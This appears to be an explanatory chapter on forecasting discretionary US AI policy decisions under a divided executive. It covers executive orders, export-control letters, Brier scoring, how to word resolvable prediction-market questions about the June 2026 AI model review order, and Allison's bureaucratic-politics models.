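# Forecasting AI Policy Decisions When the Executive Branch Is Divided

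## Decisions that the law does not settle

Governments make many of their choices about artificial intelligence (AI) without passing a new law. In the United States, the president signs executive orders, the Commerce Department grants or refuses permission to export advanced chips, and officials send individual companies instructions that take effect the same day. Older statutes give these officials the power to act and mostly let them choose whether to use it, so the text of a statute gives limited help in estimating how probable each outcome is. A forecaster also has to look at the officials, who often disagree and form factions that work for different outcomes. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described a new White House task force that had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

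### Fixed and discretionary decisions

A statute can settle a matter in advance by setting a date on which something starts, imposing a duty on an official, or putting the question to a vote with known rules. For example, federal law requires executive orders to be published in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, unless they bind only federal agencies and officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction for Congress, explains the rule and its exceptions. Anyone asked whether a newly signed order will appear in the journal can largely answer the question by reading that statute.

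A discretionary decision is one that the law allows but does not require, so officials choose whether, when and how to act. Legal texts usually grant this discretion with "may" rather than "shall". For example, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, and its *Revocation or suspension of licenses* makes every export licence subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS (2011) made clear that it need not wait for a violation and that a foreign-policy interest is reason enough. A forecaster can learn from these rules that BIS may cancel any licence on any day, but not whether or when it will. BIS had held this power for at least fourteen years when it started cancelling licences in May 2025. *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that it had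 halted shipments to China of chip-design software and civil aviation items.

A forecaster can still learn from the law which outcomes are possible, who has to sign, and how soon a signature can take effect. The same document often fixes some matters and leaves others to officials. The June 2026 executive order on AI, for instance, set a date of 1 August for a voluntary framework on government access to new models before release, but left the contents to officials (Rubin, Gass and colleagues 2026). They finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

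A legal deadline also does not guarantee that the penalty for missing it will be enforced. Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell the app or lose the US market. The next day President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. A forecast based only on the statute would have been wrong about the result.

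### The tools and their speed

An executive has six main tools for acting without the legislature. They differ in how quickly officials can use them and reverse the action, and both speeds limit what a forecaster can expect to happen by a given deadline.

| Tool | Time to issue | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Weeks or months by the usual route; a day if the president skips it | One signature, by this president or a later one |
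| Agency rule with public comment | Many months, often more than a year | The same procedure again |
| Export licence | Weeks or months for each application | No notice needed |
| Letter to a single company | Hours | One more letter |
| Guidance | Days | Days |
| Declining to enforce | Immediate | Immediate |

An executive order is a written directive from the president, normally to the rest of the government. President Kennedy set the usual process in 1962. A draft goes to the White House budget office, which circulates it to interested agencies, and then to the Justice Department's lawyers. The White House Staff Secretary then makes sure that the president's offices support it and passes it to the president with a note of any remaining disagreement. Richards reports that this commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. Each round gives a losing faction another chance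 to object or leak the draft. But presidents face no penalty for skipping this process, and they have skipped it for important orders. Scholarship that Richards cites suggests that they are more likely to do so when the subject is sensitive or they fear leaks, and both conditions are common when factions are fighting. The normal timetable is therefore a poor guide to how soon an order could be issued.

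Agencies have less freedom than presidents. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them before it issues a binding rule. Repealing a rule takes the same steps, and courts can throw out a repeal that the agency justifies poorly. If an agency has not published a proposal, a forecaster can put the probability of a final rule within three months close to zero. The main exception is export controls, which matter most for AI. Congress exempted export-control rules from this procedure in 2018, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can put one into force immediately and take comments afterwards.

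An export licence permits one company to send a particular item to a particular customer. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out how the bureau handles applications and how long it may take. A 1995 presidential order requires the agencies to settle each application or send it to the president within 90 days, not counting various pauses. Under the regulations, BIS must decide applications without referring them to other agencies "to the maximum extent possible", though it may consult them. In practice, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. Some trade needs no application because it falls under a standing exemption, known as a licence exception. BIS can suspend or revoke these exceptions as well as licences, according to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

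BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on a single firm by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for something it could freely ship the day before. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the requirement binds immediately and involves no public comment. It may not bind anyone else. Some recipients think the letters unfair, particularly because the bureau does not always write to their competitors, according to trade lawyer Nancy Fischer in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, S&P Global (2026) reported. An official may therefore be able to use a letter to impose a requirement that would have been rejected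 if Commerce had decided jointly with those departments.

The best-known case shows how quickly Commerce can impose and withdraw controls. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce used a letter in June 2026 to control foreign access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, and withdrew the controls 18 days later. Lawyers, including contributors to the Harvard Law Review, were still arguing afterwards over whether export law authorized the controls. Their argument may matter in court some day, but it did not affect whether Commerce sent the letter.

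Other BIS letters are milder. *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes several, including "red flag" letters and letters that alert a company to a suspect foreign buyer. The document it summarises is guidance, in which an agency explains how it interprets its rules or plans to use its discretion. Unlike a rule, guidance does not bind the public, and the agency can withdraw it within days. Companies tend to follow it anyway, because the agency that wrote it also decides on their licences and investigates their mistakes.

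The last tool is to leave a rule in place without enforcing it. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1985, US courts have mostly refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce, which makes non-enforcement a faster alternative to repeal. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports worldwide, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. Whether the rule would be formally repealed by June and whether it would have any effect in June were therefore separate forecasting questions.

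### The American offices that recur

Most of the cases in the chapters that follow involve the same handful of offices.

- **White House staff** control what reaches the president. Susie Wiles, as chief of staff, coordinated the agencies on AI for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Stephen Miller replaced her on 6 November 2026, as Pantazi, Caputo and Walker (2026) reported in *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*. The president's "AI czar" is Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence.
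- **Commerce** holds the tools that bite hardest on AI companies. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Anthropic, and BIS is part of his department.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the small Commerce unit that tests new models. It has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and its officials recently received a request to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is now formally CAISSI, because "Super Intelligence" has replaced "AI" in its name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 had made that the government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
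- **Treasury** does not oversee AI testing. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, nonetheless became a central figure in mid-2026, partly because banks and other companies trust him, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* relates.
- **The Pentagon** buys AI, has a say on export licences, and can shut a supplier out of its business, as it did to Anthropic earlier in 2026.
- **The National Cyber Director** advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across agencies. Sean Cairncross lost the post in November 2026, and Kirsten Davies is acting in his place, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

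An organisation chart does not show the factions. In October 2026 Curi placed Bessent and Wiles among those encouraging some oversight of AI models, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among those who feared that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Wiles had left within five weeks. Bessent and Cairncross had also clashed over how far Treasury should be involved and how urgently Cairncross was working, but their dispute was less about policy than about who should run it.

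### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that Commerce will withdraw a licence requirement by a certain date, the outcome cannot prove that number wrong, because 70% allows for either result. A long run of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of all the events given a 70% chance, about seven in ten should occur.

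The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on each forecast. Write the probability as a figure between 0 and 1, and the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the square of the gap between them, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles everything, so in some studies the coin-flipper scores 0.50.)

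A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will on average score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The average is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%, so large gains come only where the evidence justifies a probability near 0 or 1. A forecaster who stays around 60% on an even contest between two factions will score barely better than a coin flip, but may still be doing the job well. Because the score squares the error, it also penalizes false confidence heavily. A 95% forecast that fails scores 0.90, and it takes more than two successes at 95% to make up the loss relative to the coin.

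Beating the coin is often too easy, though, because most policies do not change in most months. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether a policy will change within three months, and ten of the changes happen. Answering 0% to every question scores 0.10. Answering 10% to every question scores 0.09 and is perfectly calibrated, even though it requires no idea of which ten policies will change. An expert who scores 0.15 on the same questions has easily beaten the coin but done worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of Washington. Predicting no change can do well for a long time even where change used to be routine. By July 2026, BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008 according to a think-tank count that S&P Global cites. A forecaster who relied on the pace of earlier years would have been wrong month after month.

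Always forecasting "no change" does badly, however, once officials have turned to a tool they can use quickly. On the day after the Anthropic letter, "no change" meant that the controls would stay, but they were gone by the end of the month. Forecasts of discretionary decisions should therefore be scored against both 50% and "no change", to show how much better than each anyone can do when the officials who decide are divided.

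## Writing a question that can be scored

To compute a Brier score, someone has to code the outcome as 1 or 0, even when the event doesn't clearly fit either. Resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision: what counts as yes, what counts as no, and who judges. They matter a great deal for discretionary decisions, because officials who disagree often compromise, and the question writer's definitions of yes and no may not cover the compromise. This happened with the US order of June 2026 on government review of new AI models. Traders had bet on whether President Trump would order such a review, and after he signed the order, they disagreed about whether it counted.

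### From Mythos to the signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company delayed its release, fearing attacks on critical infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to PBS. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract at the time.

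Press accounts sorted the officials into three camps. David Sacks, the former AI czar, led those who wanted light regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led those who wanted greater barriers. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, and Bessent favoured a voluntary scheme that would give the government a first look at powerful models. *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, from the US manufacturers' trade association NAM, described only two sides, one of them "seeking to tear down all barriers to AI deployment". Anyone who pictures two camps will probably write a question with two answers and leave out the third camp's outcome.

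The officials argued in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug", meaning approval before sale. Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* also reported a dispute over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should do the testing. CAISI, the testing unit inside Commerce, announced new testing deals with AI developers, and within days its staff were told to take the web page down.

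Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May, and the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch. Overnight, Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg pressed him to drop it. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

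Lennett calls the two texts nearly identical, while *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) calls the May version broader. Both texts made the scheme voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The clearest change was that developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to others, down from up to 90. Sacks now called the order "a game-changer" because AI companies could comply without delaying their releases.

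### Prices on a disputed phrase

Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of about 25%. Around 9 May, Kalshi's contracts on a federal review order traded at 18 cents for action before 1 June, 38 cents for before 1 July and 55 cents for before 1 January 2027, according to Octagon AI (2026), a service that summarises markets. The 1 June contract had touched 25 cents two days earlier. Polymarket's contract for 31 May was at 18 cents on 5 May, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* (2026).

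Trump signed less than two days after the May deadline. The last trade listed for the May contract on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, priced yes at a tenth of a cent.

The contract for 30 June should then have been easy to price, because the timing was no longer in doubt. If traders had all read the rules the same way, the price would have risen close to 100 cents or fallen to reflect the small chance of another order that month. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026) put it at 94 cents in the hour of the signing and at 60 cents two days later. Within days Struct also showed trades at 25 cents. A later snapshot, Prediction Market Starter Kit's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026), had the contract at 27% with its resolution still pending. The 94-cent price deserves little weight because traders had put only about $1,000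 into the contract before 3 June, while the lower prices had tens of thousands of dollars behind them. Traders did not give their reasons, but little besides the contract's wording was still in doubt.

Polymarket's rules required Trump to sign a law or take executive action that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal process for reviewing public releases of new models. People who had bought yes could make a good case that the order qualified. The rules never used the word "mandatory". A process for "reviewing or approving" releases counted, so the government did not need a veto. The process could also be limited to models that met some criterion, such as cybersecurity risk. The order fits that description because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to be "covered frontier models", and developers may then let the government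 examine them.

The case for resolving the question "no" rests on details of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", which normally happens before public release, but the contract concerned public release itself. The order also gave officials 60 days to design the scheme, until 1 August, so a review process might well not exist on 30 June. The first sentence of Polymarket's rules accepted an action that "directs" a process, but two sentences later the rules required that a qualifying action "must create" one. They also excluded "non-binding statements", which a sceptic could stretch to cover a voluntary scheme.

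Polymarket later added a contract for 31 July, and Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* showed it at 59 cents, on barely $500 of trading. If the June order had plainly met the rules, Polymarket would have had no reason to add another contract. The new contract also expired one day before the scheme was due.

According to Octagon AI's summary of the terms, Kalshi's first set of contracts covered a presidential action "establishing or directing" a federal review process, so the action did not have to create the process itself. The June order looks more like a yes under those terms than under Polymarket's, although most people would say the two exchanges were offering bets on the same event. Kalshi's later contract required a "mandatory" process. The order is clearly a no under that wording, because under its section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes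 mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people do not bet money, used a third wording in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covered all of 2026. The question was still open in late June, with 820 forecasters and a probability of 21%. Its list of key factors included "Watered down EO", referring to an executive order on AI security, as a reason to think a yes less likely.

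A small calculation shows how much a judge's reading can change a forecaster's record. Suppose four forecasters gave probabilities for Kalshi's three deadlines on 9 May. One copied the market prices, one said 50% each time, and one predicted no change and said 0% each time. The fourth had good sources in the White House, knew that an order was close, and said 60%, 90% and 95%. If the judges accept the June order, the results are no, yes and yes. If they reject it and nothing else qualifies before 2027, all three results are no.

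| Forecaster | Brier score if the order counts | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices (18%, 38%, 55%) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No change (0%) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Good sources (60%, 90%, 95%) | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The forecaster who knew most about the White House ranks first in one column and last in the other, though the officials did the same things in both. For a single question with a stated probability *p*, the scores under the two readings differ by 1 − 2*p*. The judge's choice of reading doesn't affect the score of a 50% forecast, but it changes the score of a 95% forecast by 0.90, so vague wording does most harm to the confident forecasts that ought to earn the best scores.

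### Splitting the question

A price of 40 cents can come from very different beliefs. One trader may think there is an 80% chance that the president signs in time and a 50% chance that the judges will count what he signs, which multiplies to 40%. Another may put the chance of a signature at 45% and the chance that the judges count it at 90%, which multiplies to 40.5%. If he signs in time, the first trader should move to 50% and the second to 90%. Nobody can tell from the original price which of them understood the White House better.

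It is better to ask separately when officials will act, what legal form the action will take, how strong it will be, and whether it will survive.

Timing is simplest, provided that the question covers any action of the general kind and leaves its strength to another question.

Legal form means the instrument and the person who issues it. The answer to a loose question such as "Will the government test new models before release?" was arguably already yes in May, when CAISI announced its testing deals. Those deals could not satisfy Kalshi's contract, which required the president's signature and excluded actions by cabinet members. Later in June, Commerce restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by letter. That was far harsher than anything in the order, but it probably would not have counted on either exchange. A forecaster who cares about what happens to AI companies should therefore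 write one question for each plausible instrument, or one question that names them all.

The factions fought over how strong the policy would be. The question "Will it be mandatory?" has the same answer for the May draft and the June order, yet the May draft provoked a campaign that stopped a signing. The obvious difference was the number of days the government could examine a model before release. A better question would have asked for that number, with the forecaster dividing 100% among ranges such as none, 1 to 30, 31 to 90, and more than 90. The question must also define "release". The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that sharing with trusted partners usually precedes public release, so the delay for the public can exceed 30 days. Sacks thought the same clause didn't require companies to delay at all.

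Whether an action lasts should be a separate question, because officials can withdraw these actions quickly. For Commerce's controls on the Anthropic models, "imposed in June" would have resolved yes and "still in force 30 days later" would have resolved no. The second question makes sense only if officials act, so its rules should cancel it, without scoring anyone, if they don't.

The annual *State of AI* report gives an example of what goes wrong without the split. It had predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* marks the forecast "partially resolved". A Brier score has no value for that. As two questions, the first would have had a score within months,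 while the second waited for the judges. (Whether an order to sue states "bans" their laws is another matter that the wording left open.)

Split in this way on 9 May, the question about model review would have produced answers that hardly anyone could dispute.

| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Does the president sign a text on government testing of new AI models before 1 June? | No |
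| Timing | Does he sign one before 1 July? | Yes |
| Legal form | Is it an executive order? | Yes |
| Strength | Must developers take part? | No |
| Strength | How many days of access can the government have before a model goes to other partners? | Up to 30 |
| Survival | Is the order still in force 60 days after he signs it? | Yes |

### Naming the document

Polymarket said it would decide the question using official information from the government or, failing that, "a consensus of credible reporting". On 2 June the two differed on timing, which matters for a contract about "public release". NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described tests up to 30 days before companies release models to the public, but under the order itself the window closes earlier, before release to trusted partners. The press and lawyers also differed on the order's significance.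 Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) stressed that it did not mandate safety tests, while Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, called it the first order to give the federal government a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced systems.

A question should name one document that settles it, such as the text of the order on the White House website, and should use press reports only if that text does not appear by a stated date. It should also say which date counts, because a president signs an order on one day, the White House may post it later, and the *Federal Register* prints it later still. A 2026 dispute over another Polymarket contract shows why this matters. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large stock of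 bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only afterwards, and Polymarket settled the contract as no. Two traders sued, alleging that the exchange had added, after the fact, a requirement that the sale be publicly confirmed by the deadline, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

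Anyone using a market's price as a forecast should read the exchange's rules rather than a summary. Orrery's page for the June contract counted down to midnight Coordinated Universal Time at the start of 30 June, but Polymarket's rules set the deadline at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day, almost 28 hours later. Presidents sometimes sign documents on the last day of a month, and a signing on 30 June would have fallen between the two deadlines.

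Some decisions leave no public document. The June order classified the benchmarking process, and officials finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. A question about which models the framework covers could stay unanswerable for years. The writer can instead ask about something public, such as whether a developer has said it gave the government early access, or can keep the question and state that it becomes void if the framework is still secret on a given date.

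### Deciding how a compromise counts

Before assigning any probability, the question writer can list the result each faction wants, add the possible compromises, and decide whether each would resolve the question as yes or no. In May 2026 that list would have included no order, a mandatory review, and a voluntary one. By the middle of the month, a question writer without inside information could easily have thought of the voluntary version, given CAISI's deals and Hassett's retreat from his FDA remark. Stating in the rules whether a voluntary process counts would have removed the main ground for dispute.

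Other contracts have had the same problem. In March 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a strategic bitcoin reserve stocked with confiscated coins. Polymarket had a contract on whether the government would hold bitcoin in its reserves by late April, but its terms excluded confiscated coins, and The Defiant reported that the market stalled. In June 2026 more than $120 million depended on whether a memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran, which critics called an interim measure, was a "permanent peace deal". Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and 99% of the voting power backed yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Someone who read the question literally could easily have lost money. A forecaster answering someone else's badly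 worded question is partly predicting how the judges will rule, and it helps to write that probability down separately.

Whether the compromise should count as a yes depends on what the forecast is for. An investor worried about product delays may want to count it only if the government can hold up a release. Someone who wants to know whether officials will see dangerous models early should count a voluntary scheme, as long as developers take part.

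A precisely worded question can produce a clear answer and still be the wrong question to ask. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but Fenwick notes that the federal government is a major customer of many developers, and Taft expects that participation may become an industry norm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction". If they are right, the answer to "Is review mandatory?" could remain no for years while every large developer submitted its models. The remedy is to add a question about conduct, such as "Will Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each state publicly that they gave the government access before their next major release?" The answers to the two questions might differ, and a forecaster can learn from getting one right and the other wrong.

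### Asking for several deadlines

Kalshi's prices of 9 May also imply a forecast of timing. Subtracting the price for each deadline from the price for the next gives 18% for the rest of May, 20% for June, 17% for July to December, and 45% for no order before 2027. Traders evidently thought that if the White House did not act by the end of June, it probably would not act before 2027, since the months after June averaged less than three points each. A single question with a December deadline would not have shown this. With only a May deadline, a forecaster who expected an order in late May would have been scored as wrong, even though Trump came within hours of signing one on the 21st.

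Deadlines work best when the writer spaces them out and keeps them away from official due dates, around which small slips are common. The June order gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share information on software flaws, which meant 2 July. The administration launched it, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July, as Faegre Drinker (2026) reported. "Launched by 2 July" is a no and "launched by 31 July" is a yes. ("Formed by 2 July" might be either, since officials may have set it up before they announced it.)

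Forecasts of one decision at several deadlines are not independent tests, however. One signature on 2 June settled every later deadline, so a forecaster who misjudged Trump's willingness to sign would have been wrong on all of them. When averaging scores over a year, it is safer to average the deadlines for each decision first, so that each decision counts once.

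## Finding who decides: the study of bureaucratic politics

A forecaster with a well-written question still has to find out whose decisions will determine the answer. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in American foreign policy, and they call their main theory bureaucratic politics. According to this theory, government actions often result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and goals, and the result may be something none of them wanted. A forecaster who accepts this spends less time considering which policy would serve the country best and more time finding out who has to agree.

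### Three explanations of a blockade

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, set out the standard account of bureaucratic politics in a 1969 article and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. He used three models of government in turn to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade.

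The rational-actor model treats a government as one person. The analyst works out the government's goals and options, then assumes it picked the option that best served those goals. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade because it put pressure on Moscow without starting a war. Many commentators on AI policy reason the same way, for example when they predict that Washington will tighten chip export controls because it is competing with China. But if half the cabinet thinks competition calls for tighter controls and the other half thinks it calls for looser ones, the national interest supports either forecast.

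In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow routines, and its leaders mostly choose among things the organisations already know how to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the head of the Navy what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. The admiral waved the Navy's manual of regulations at him and said it was all in there. The model gives forecasters a reason to expect an agency to do next month roughly what it did last month. This "no change" forecast fails when leaders change course abruptly. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) gives President Nixon's visit to China as an example.

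"Bureaucratic politics" usually refers to the bargaining model, which Allison called governmental politics. In this model, officials share power, disagree about what to do, and push, trade and persuade until they reach an outcome. Allison compared an outside analyst to someone watching chess on a screen who assumes that one person is moving the white pieces, when several people with different plans may be sharing control of them.

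Allison rewrote the book in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow, who had helped to transcribe Kennedy's secret recordings of the crisis meetings. The new edition has far more evidence about 1962, but Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, found the bargaining model almost unchanged. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that the rewrite neither explained the crisis nor fixed the conceptual problems.

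### How officials fight

Morton Halperin took part in such fights as a Pentagon official in the 1960s before writing about them. He and Allison merged the organisational and bargaining models in 1972, and in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) he described how officials come to equate the nation's security with the health of their own organisation. That health depends on resources, influence and reputation, according to the summary in E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*. All three are limited, so one department's gain is often another's loss. Halperin also described the usual manoeuvres, such as leaking a draft, keeping a rival out of the discussion, or reaching the president first.

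His main case was the American defence against ballistic missiles. In late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with strong support in Congress, wanted a large system to stop Soviet missiles. McNamara wanted none. President Johnson put money in the budget but held off building while diplomats sought arms talks with Moscow. The talks did not take place, and in September 1967 McNamara gave a speech in which he argued against a large system and then announced a small one, officially to protect against China. Eighteen months later Nixon changed the plan again, to protect missile silos instead of cities.

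Allison used the term "action channel" for the regular route by which officials draft, clear, sign and carry out a type of decision. The channel largely determines who takes part, at what stage, and with what advantages. For instance, a weapons purchase goes through the annual budget, while a crisis goes to whichever advisers the president summons.

Allison also popularised the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's job predicts the official's opinion. Some writers call it Miles' law, after a federal budget official. Allison thought it highly reliable for budgets and purchasing. In the late 1940s, for example, an admiral predictably called the Air Force's new B-36 bomber a bad gamble, and the Air Force secretary defended it. On other subjects, Allison expected people's convictions and obligations to others to matter as well.

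### Tracing a decision

The theory suggests a few things to look up before putting a number on a discretionary decision.

1. **Name the channel.** The same policy can often go through several, so list every instrument that could produce it.
2. **List the people.** Write down who must sign, who can block or delay, and who can speak to the final decider without going through anyone else. People in the last group may hold no relevant office.
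3. **Find out whose draft is on the table.** Rivals usually argue over an existing text, and its author has already decided what the argument is about.

The notes to Rosati (1981), *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework*, contain an example of the last point from the first US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had the formal right to propose the American position in 1968, but the Pentagon considered the agency dovish. Halperin's group persuaded the agency and the State Department to let it prepare the proposal, which the agency then formally presented to the Joint Chiefs. One historian of the talks believed that the Chiefs accepted it only because it left out limits on multiple warheads and missile defences. An outsider who looked up which agency was legally responsible would not have learned that Halperin's group had prepared the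 proposal.

For AI decisions in Washington, the lists differ a great deal between instruments.

| Decision | Who signs | Who else has a formal say |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Budget office, interested agencies, Justice Department lawyers (the president may skip them) |
| Export licence | Commerce | In practice, State, Defense and Energy |
| "Is informed" letter to one company | Commerce | Nobody outside Commerce |
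| Pentagon supply-chain-risk designation | The defense secretary | Nobody outside the Pentagon |

The more offices that must clear a decision, the longer it is likely to take. Suppose each office has an 80% chance of clearing a draft in a given month, independently of the others. A letter that needs one office then has an 80% chance of going out that month, while an order that needs five has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real offices do not decide independently, because the president can move all of them at once, so the true figure for five is probably higher. The order should still take longer than the letter unless the president steps in.

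### Presidents who overrule

The most damaging objection is that the president has power over the other bargainers. Krasner pointed out that presidents choose the department heads, can dismiss them, and decide who gets a hearing. During the missile crisis Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose post as attorney general did not entitle him to a part in it. After the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, Kennedy's committee of crisis advisers, ExCom, decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base in Cuba, and Kennedy vetoed the decision. Krasner concluded that agencies make policy on their own only when the president is not paying attention.

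In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) asked why a president would bargain with people he can fire. They found two reasons in the older literature. Officials may have supporters outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for the president, or they may know things he does not. Neither reason always holds, since a president can ask several sources for information or find allies of his own. They also cited Robert Art, who argued in 1973 that senior advisers often agree, as they did on sending troops to Korea and the Dominican Republic, and that the president has more freedom to do as he likes when they are split. If Art is right, deep divisions in a cabinet make the president's own views more important to a forecaster and the number of officials on each side less important.

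Some disagreements also don't lead to bargaining, because officials who share a goal and differ only about how to reach it will try to persuade each other before offering a trade. David Sacks and Scott Bessent can both want American AI to stay ahead of China and disagree about whether government testing would slow it down. New evidence could settle such a dispute quickly. For example, Axios reported that after Anthropic announced Mythos, Susie Wiles, who did not usually work on AI, was receptive to Bessent's worries about banks.

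Bendor and Hammond's other complaint was that the bargaining model is too loose to test. Allison allowed for position, personality, skill, reputation, past commitments and plain mistakes, without saying how much each one matters. Bendor and Hammond called the result an "analytical kitchen sink". Many of his propositions do not follow from his assumptions, so confirming one is little evidence that the theory is sound. The looseness matters for forecasting because an analyst can always find, after the event, some advantage that the winner had.

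Defenders of the approach have mostly replied by narrowing it. Halperin himself, writing with Arnold Kanter in 1973, granted that the president's influence is "qualitatively different" from anyone else's and that he will be a principal figure in any decision people consider important. Rosati compared policy on the nuclear talks under Johnson and Nixon and found that the bargaining structure was less common than scholars assumed. Where it did exist, officials did not always compromise. He separated three situations according to who is involved:

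- If the president is heavily involved, he and his staff dominate.
- If the president is not involved but several agencies are, they bargain.
- If neither is much involved, a single office settles the matter. The State Department's regional bureau ran the American response to a 1971 insurgency in Sri Lanka in this way, and no other agency objected.

Hoyt proposed three similar conditions for using the model. Officials must decide in a group, they must disagree, and nobody in the group can be strong enough to settle the matter alone. The missile crisis does not meet these conditions, so it is an odd founding case for the model. Kennedy missed most of the early ExCom meetings and then announced that he had chosen a blockade. He had favoured an air strike until he learned that the Air Force could not make it precise. That change of mind fits the organisational model better than the bargaining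 one, since an organisation's abilities limited the president's options.

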